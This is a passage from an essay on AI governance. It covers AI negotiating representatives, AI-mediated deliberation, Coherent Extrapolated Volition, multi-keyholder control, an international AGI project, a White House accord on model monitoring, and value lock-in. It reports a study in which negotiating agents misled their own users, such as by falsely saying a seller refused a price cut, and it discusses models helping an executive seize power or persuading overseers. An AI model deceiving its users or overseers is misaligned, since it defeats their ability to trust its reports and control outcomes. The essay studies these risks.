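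People might avoid such losses by supervising their representatives. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in 11,200 negotiations using eight models. They compared agents that had only written instructions with agents whose user could also give guidance, answer questions and reject the final deal. Another AI model played the user, and only one side had a user.

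The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average. Users who guided their agent only at the start gained 7%, and those who left everything to the agent gained nothing. Most of the improvement came from games about price or dividing money. There was no significant gain in the two games where the parties divided several kinds of goods, perhaps because a good deal there depends on finding trades that suit both sides. If everyone supervised their agents, some of the advantage would presumably cancel out.

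Agents with a user also behaved worse. In 14.3% of negotiations they misled that user, for example by claiming that a seller had refused to lower the price when the seller had not. Misleading or improper conduct towards the other side rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. Neither kind of misconduct was associated with better deals. The rate of misconduct towards users ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce it.

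Requiring people to approve every deal would therefore be a weak safeguard if they had to rely on the agent's account of the talks. The simulated users in Pan and colleagues' experiment could not read the messages between the agents. Real users should be able to read them, although someone whose agent makes hundreds of small deals a day probably won't read many.

### Representatives that deliberate

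Krier accepts that willingness to pay should not settle every question. For decisions about community values, he suggests representatives could negotiate with equal votes, whatever their users' wealth. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing website, Habermolt, where AI representatives deliberate in a similar way.

On Habermolt, an AI representative interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It regularly checks for new discussions, joins those for which it assesses that it has enough information, and writes an opinion on the user's behalf. It may also propose a statement for the whole group. Every representative ranks the proposed statements, and the Schulze method combines the rankings to pick a winner. Users can edit their representative's notes, opinions and rankings at any time. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 discussions, with 159 representatives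 and 2,404 opinions.

If representatives reflected their users well, their opinions should be about as varied as the users are. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, with higher scores meaning less variety. Opinions scored 0.745 when representatives wrote them from their notes and 0.649 when they wrote them after interviewing the user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive.

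Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may already hold more unusual views. But the results are consistent with the worrying possibility that representatives use the model's default answers when they lack information about the user. If millions of people used such representatives, what looked like public opinion could partly be the default answers of a few AI models. Letting people bring their own representatives may not solve this, since opinions from outside agents were just as similar to one another.

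The researchers also used two AI models to judge ten ways of producing a group statement, across ten discussions. Habermolt's own method produced the most representative statements, but the judges gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. A single AI model that read all the opinions and was told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, though one judge found its statements much less representative than Habermolt's and the other found them slightly less so. Specific proposals are bound to lose some support, because people can object to a particular budget or deadline. No human participants judged the statements, so it is unclear whether users would have recognised their own views in them.

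Only 8 of the 91 people whose hosted representatives had submitted opinions ever revised one, even though the site emailed them weekly about a contribution that might misrepresent them. The others may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. Correcting a representative's notes changed only its future opinions, so earlier mistakes would remain in other discussions unless the user found and fixed each one.

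Low and colleagues also ask whether deliberation can still change people's minds if AI representatives do all the arguing, since the people they represent wouldn't hear the reasons that might have persuaded them.

### Better representatives for people with less money

Krier suggests that governments or charities provide a basic AI representative to people who cannot afford one, much as courts provide public defenders, or that everyone could receive vouchers or an allowance of computing power. He would support its use generously for democratic decisions, healthcare and education, but not for parking disputes.

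Guaranteeing everyone an AI representative would greatly help people who would otherwise have none. But Haiku was a competent negotiator, and its users still got worse prices than Opus users. A guaranteed representative would therefore have to improve as the models on the other side did. People should also be able to choose who supplies it, because one run by the government would have a conflict of interest when its user was in a dispute with the government.

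A marketplace could instead require both sides to use equally capable models, as in Zhu and colleagues' baseline. A rental platform could enforce this for negotiations on its own site, but it couldn't stop a landlord from using a better model elsewhere to plan the negotiation. Equal models also wouldn't give both sides equal information, since the landlord knows how many other people have applied.

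Representatives could also owe their users a duty of loyalty, as lawyers do. This would bar the companies that supply them from taking payments to favour certain sellers or revealing the most a user would pay. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* notes that customers today cannot see whether an agent promotes sponsored products or keeps their information private. Krier expects competition to remove disloyal agents because users could switch very easily. The employees in Project Deal give reason to doubt this, since people will not leave a representative whose failings they don't notice. Regulators or consumer groups could expose such failings by running the same negotiation through many representatives and publishing the results.

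An AI representative's loyalty to its user also needs limits. Deceiving the other side may serve the user well, but it harms someone who had no part in choosing the representative.

### Interests that should not be for sale

In one of Krier's examples, delivery trucks pay a fee to enter a street where a child has asthma, or take another route. A family that cannot pay its rent might accept a very low fee, even though the child, who had no say in the deal, would suffer the harm. The law could set a pollution limit that no deal may exceed, and Krier agrees that the state must define basic rights. But politics would then have to decide what people may trade, which is the hardest part of the dispute.

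Some offers also pressure people who refuse them. Krier imagines a health insurer offering a discount to customers whose representatives discourage them from buying sugary food. If most healthy eaters accepted, the insurer could assume that the remaining customers were expensive and raise their premiums, including those of people who refused only because they wanted to keep their shopping private.

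Some bans on sales protect other people as well as the seller, and the ban on selling votes is the clearest example. If a politician could buy 10 million votes for €50 each, they might gain control of a country for €500 million, and people who had refused to sell would have to live under the result. Krier does not propose this, and he tries to keep wealth out of such decisions through equal-vote negotiations. However, someone would have to decide which questions go to a vote and which go to the highest bidder, and wealthy people would have a strong incentive to influence that choice.

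Krier's best answer for people with little money is collective bargaining. The representatives of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting a factory's emissions. This would work well if the factory needed the residents' consent, but coordination wouldn't help them sell it if the law already let the factory pollute. People without wages or capital after full automation would be in a similar position unless they had rights that others needed to buy. The factory's owners could also coordinate with other companies, and *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* lists collusion between agents among the risks.

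Bargaining with a government is harder still, because no outside court can force it to keep its word. Krier calls this the "political Coase theorem" problem, a term he takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Suppose a government with an automated army offered every citizen €1,000 a month to give up elections, and everyone accepted. If it stopped paying a year later, the citizens would already have sold the votes they needed to remove it. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would discourage a government from breaking such a deal, but they can work only while someone can still punish it.

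## One system for everyone, or several that check each other

A government that nobody can punish might still keep its promises if it relied on an AI system that served everyone's interests. Some researchers have therefore tried to define a goal that would make one very powerful AI system safe for everybody. Others would rather prevent any government, company or AI system from acting alone.

### Acting on what people would want

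In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that an AI system far more capable than people should aim to do what humanity would want if people knew more, could think for longer, were closer to the people they hope to be, and had matured together. The system should act only where people's wishes under those conditions would agree.

Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to take box B. Harder cases require more guesswork. For example, if Fred wants to kill Steve out of a hatred he would disown after reflection, his volition does not include the murder.

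Yudkowsky would give a wish less weight if it was hard to predict, contradicted the person's other wishes, or would be difficult to explain to that person today. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. He gives no formula, but if we multiplied the number of people by the strength of their preference, the 10% would win once they cared more than six times as much. The AI would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would call a programmer or shut down.

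The proposal's main attraction is that it would not put the builders in charge. Yudkowsky thinks programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and that any fixed list of moral principles they wrote would leave out most of what people care about. To show why rivals might accept his approach, he imagines terrorists who want to advise an American programmer building a superintelligence. They know he will never adopt their religion, so their best advice is to include everyone and correct for his own errors. He would give them the same advice if they were the builders. Like safeguards against coups, this approach would be easier to agree on before anyone had a clear lead.

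### Who counts, and who checks the result

Yudkowsky would begin with the people alive when the system starts. They could later extend citizenship to others, such as chimpanzees, but until then an animal's interests would count only as far as people, on reflection, cared about them. He rejects following each individual's volition separately. An infant's mind, extrapolated alone, might never develop into what we would recognise as a human adult. A system built on separate volitions also could not revise the rules for how people affect one another, whereas a collective could always choose to give individuals more independence.

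LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* names two main problems: such a system would be hard to build, and human values may not converge. On the first, it quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the task would be far beyond hopeless, but he was talking about ordinary programming, and had in mind teaching an already intelligent AI instead. The second problem is more serious. Even after a century of reflection, some people who put liberty first might still disagree with some who put the common good first. The system would then leave the matter open, which is safe but does not settle their dispute.

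Someone might also need to check the outcome before the system took over. Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. He worries that the judge could reject the future by the standards of the past, just as an American from 1800, shown the year 2000, might have been horrified by interracial marriage. The judge would be the only person outside the system who could catch a mistake, but could also decide humanity's future alone.

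The system would still be a single controller even if the prediction were accurate. Yudkowsky replies that humanity would stay in charge, because the AI would replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes required it. However, the AI would work out those wishes itself. People who objected could be told that wiser versions of themselves agreed, and they would have no vote or labour to withhold. Yudkowsky says we should not believe a politician who claims to follow someone's volition while that person protests. He thinks an AI could be different because it might predict people far better than politicians do, but the people affected would struggle to verify that.

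He also changed his mind about one protection within days of writing it down. If every change needed broad agreement, the programmers' first version would be almost impossible to replace, so he decided a sufficiently strong majority might need the power to rewrite the whole procedure. That would make it easier to correct the programmers' mistakes, but also to remove safeguards for minorities.

### A parliament of moral views

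*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), by Toby Newberry and Toby Ord, describes a "moral parliament" for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. Imaginary delegates represent the theories, with seats in proportion to how likely that person thinks each theory is, and they negotiate and vote on what to do. An AI system that served many people could instead give seats to groups in proportion to their size, without requiring their values to converge.

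Under majority rule, a group with 60% of the seats would win every vote and could ignore everyone else. Newberry and Ord discuss an alternative called proportional chances voting, in which an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning.

Suppose 60 delegates want to turn a forest into farmland and 40 want a nature reserve. Each side values its own plan at 1 and the other's at 0. If they cannot agree, the lottery is worth 0.6 to the farming side and 0.4 to the conservation side. A compromise that allowed farms but protected the rivers and the oldest woodland might be worth 0.8 and 0.5, so both sides would prefer it to the lottery. Under majority rule, the farming side would refuse the compromise because it could get 1 by outvoting the other side. The lottery protects the minority by improving its expected result if talks fail, even if the delegates never draw lots.

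But it also gives fringe groups a chance. A faction with 1% of the seats that refused every compromise would have about a 40% chance of winning at least one of fifty votes. If it proposed abolishing the parliament, one win would be enough. Somebody would have to write and enforce limits that no vote could override. If a single AI system played all the delegates, its operator could also misrepresent some of them without changing the voting rule.

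### Ways to divide control

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, want the state, companies, the public and AI systems to check one another. They treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor because of what these systems do, such as screening job applicants and deciding on loans, without claiming that they are persons. Their proposal relies on the institutions of liberal democracies, so it has to be in place before AI weakens those institutions.

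A government could start by using AI from several independent providers. If one provider's model secretly favoured its maker, officials might notice that the other models gave different advice. This works only if the models do not share the same fault. When Martorell and colleagues varied the nationality of users and their targets, they found that American and Chinese models had political biases in the same direction. Adding a supplier from a rival country would not have exposed those biases. Refusal rates also varied between languages, but the variations differed by model and largely cancelled out on average, so using several models would help with that fault.

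Having many providers also helps little if most people use the same one. Martorell and colleagues tested 24 models, but these were equivalent to only 5.3 equally popular models when weighted by their traffic over 30 days on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many models. One model accounted for 40% of their combined traffic.

Requiring several parties to approve an action goes further than having several suppliers, because each party can help block the action. For example, a defence ministry might be unable to change the instructions of its autonomous weapons until a judge, a parliamentary committee and a senior officer had each entered a separate key. Without such a rule, a ministry that one supplier refused could go to another, as the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic showed.

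In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose building part of the check into AI agents by imposing legal duties directly on them. They argue that agents in high-stakes roles, such as government, should be loyal to their users only within the law, and should refuse orders that break core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Older proposals required programmers to translate laws into code, but current models can read and reason about laws as people write them.

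This would stop a president from using AI officials for an openly illegal act. It would be less useful when the law was unclear, or against a ruler who could change the law first. Two federal courts disagreed on whether the government could label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so an AI official asked to carry out the ban might have had a good legal argument for either obeying or refusing. Someone would need to decide whose interpretation the AI should follow, and that person or court would gain power.

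Legislators could also put an expiry date on any authority they delegated to AI. An automated border force, for instance, would stop working after a year unless parliament renewed its mandate. Its supporters would then need a majority to keep it, instead of its opponents needing one to abolish it. An expiry date works only if it is enforced, though. Roman dictators traditionally served for no more than six months, but Julius Caesar still became dictator for life.

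### An international project modelled on Intelsat

Countries could also share control of a single AI project. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) considers how to design an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can. Common models for such a project are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Forethought prefers Intelsat, an organisation that countries founded in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes.

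The philosopher Will MacAskill develops the idea in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He thinks most of the benefit would come from a monopoly on developing AGI and from limits on the leading country's ability to slide into dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found the project and ban the training of frontier models outside it. They would divide control over the chips and the trained models, and their votes would depend on their shares, with the United States holding 52%.

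That share could make the project acceptable to the United States, but it would weaken the second feature. If a simple majority could decide everything, the United States would never need another member's vote. Under a two-thirds rule, it would need partners with about another 15% of the vote. The other members' physical control of chips and models might then matter more than their votes, since they could withhold the chips and models if the United States broke the rules.

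MacAskill is not confident in all the details and wants the project to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. Intelsat is a precedent, because its members began with interim agreements and replaced them in 1973.

### How many approvals to require

Requiring more approvals makes both abuse and useful action harder. Suppose a powerful AI system has five keyholders. Each has a 10% chance of being corrupt, and each independently has a 20% chance of withholding consent from a good measure.

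| Approvals needed | Chance that corrupt keyholders can act | Chance that a good measure fails |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder only | 10% | 20% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.03% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 6% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 26% |
| All five | 0.001% | 67% |

A three-of-five rule is less vulnerable to capture than a single keyholder and blocks fewer good measures. Requiring all five to agree nearly eliminates the danger of capture, but it would block two out of three good measures, and officials might soon look for ways around it.

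The best threshold therefore depends on which mistake is worse. Launching an autonomous attack should need many approvals, but pausing a system that may be malfunctioning should need few. Yudkowsky's rule that preventing something requires less agreement than bringing it about follows the same logic. Expiry dates add the risk that a useful system will lapse. If three of the five had to renew it every year, there would be a 45% chance of at least one failed renewal in ten years. A lapse would be a minor nuisance for a tax office but could be disastrous for an air defence system.

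All these figures assume that the keyholders err independently. If all five always followed the same AI model's advice, a 10% chance that someone had compromised the model would mean a 10% chance of capture, no better than with a single keyholder. Even if they usually thought for themselves, a 2% chance that a compromised model could persuade all five would raise the risk under the three-of-five rule from 0.9% to 2.8%. The same problem arises if one president appoints all five. To stay independent, keyholders would need different appointers and different AI advisers, as well as separate keys.

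### The White House accord

The main American agreement on controlling frontier AI falls far short of this. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, use an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

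Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it creates no legal requirement, imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that it has no government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The companies will meet to set the standards themselves. A company could openly withdraw without breaking any rule in the accord, though publicly lying about its compliance might violate other laws.

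The accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a model's release. Even the external auditor only reports to the company's own board committee. The risks the accord lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain unintended access to computer systems. It aims for models to behave "as intended" but doesn't specify whose intentions count. A developer could pass the audit with a model that obeyed the company's chief executive perfectly, even though such a model could help him seize power.

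There are reasons to start this modestly. National Law Review notes that detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete, and that banks and public companies already rely on independent audits. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A new government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

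The companies were still setting deadlines on 3 December, when they met with members of the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. These dates make broken promises easier for the public to notice, but the accord still has no penalty for breaking them.

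### The case for a single controller

Separate AI projects do not automatically check one another. If five companies can each release a dangerous system without the others' agreement, and each has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is about 23%. Competition could also raise each company's risk, because a developer that stopped to test its models might lose its lead. A single project could slow down without being overtaken.

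In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom extends this argument to the whole world. He defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making body at the highest level. It could prevent arms races and wars that separate states cannot reliably avoid, and it could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system. MacAskill's international project is based on similar reasoning but covers only AI development.

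The 23% figure is a fair reason to limit the number of projects, but it leaves out what happens after a mistake. If one of five companies released a dangerous system, the other four might be able to contain it with comparable AI, which nobody else would have if a sole controller made the same mistake. The comparison also assumes that a sole controller would be as careful as the average competitor, but the people most determined to win that position may be less trustworthy than most.

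Trying to create a single controller could also cause the war it was supposed to prevent, if governments outside MacAskill's project attacked before it succeeded. An offer to share the benefits could make an attack less likely, but only if those governments believed the offer would still stand once they could no longer retaliate.

States can also race less without merging their AI projects. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons by treaty while remaining enemies. AI may be harder to monitor than missiles, so such treaties might fail, but countries could then negotiate another. One project with several keyholders is a reasonable compromise if countries can keep the keyholders independent. If they cannot, several imperfect projects would be safer than a monopoly that one person could capture.

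### Decisions that might last indefinitely

A mistake in designing any of these systems would matter much more if nobody could correct it later. Lock-in occurs when values, institutions or a division of resources become fixed for an extremely long time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that permanently loyal AI systems could contribute to lock-in. Constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions survive for centuries partly because people can copy the texts exactly, and AI would let people preserve values in the same way. Without rival states, a world government's constitution might last almost indefinitely.

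Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* adds other possible causes, including space settlement, the first people who do not die of old age, and the ability to permanently alter one's own mind. Its author, MacAskill, thinks several such events are fairly likely within our lifetimes.

In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi use lock-in to argue against Bostrom's Maxipok principle, which recommends that people who want to improve the long-term future focus overwhelmingly on preventing existential catastrophes, such as human extinction. That advice makes sense if almost every possible future is either close to worthless or close to the best achievable. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that, partly because different groups may divide up the resources. If half went to people who used them well and half to people who wasted them, the future would be worth about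 half of what it could have been. Improving that division could matter a great deal, even if it didn't change the chance of extinction.

A defender of Maxipok could reply that any other improvement we make now will fade over time. MacAskill and Assadi answer that lock-in this century could make some of them last. Their summary for Forethought, *Against Maxipok*, adds that people can influence what becomes locked in, when, and whether lock-in happens at all. Their conclusion depends on how durable such arrangements would be. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* replies to MacAskill's earlier work that even a power that dominated the Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. That may be correct, but that competition would not help anyone who lived under a bad constitution before then.

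The same reply describes MacAskill as wanting a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. Such a power could give people time to reflect before anything became permanent. But it would need to be able to stop everyone else, and a government with that ability could make the pause permanent.

Countries would also struggle to agree on such a power. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of *Against Maxipok* argues that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to destroy the world, but would find it much harder to agree on any decision that locked in particular values, or even a way of making decisions. This is a good reason to begin with temporary arrangements. Rivals who would never sign a permanent constitution might accept shared control of a dangerous AI system for five years, since each could refuse to renew the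 arrangement.
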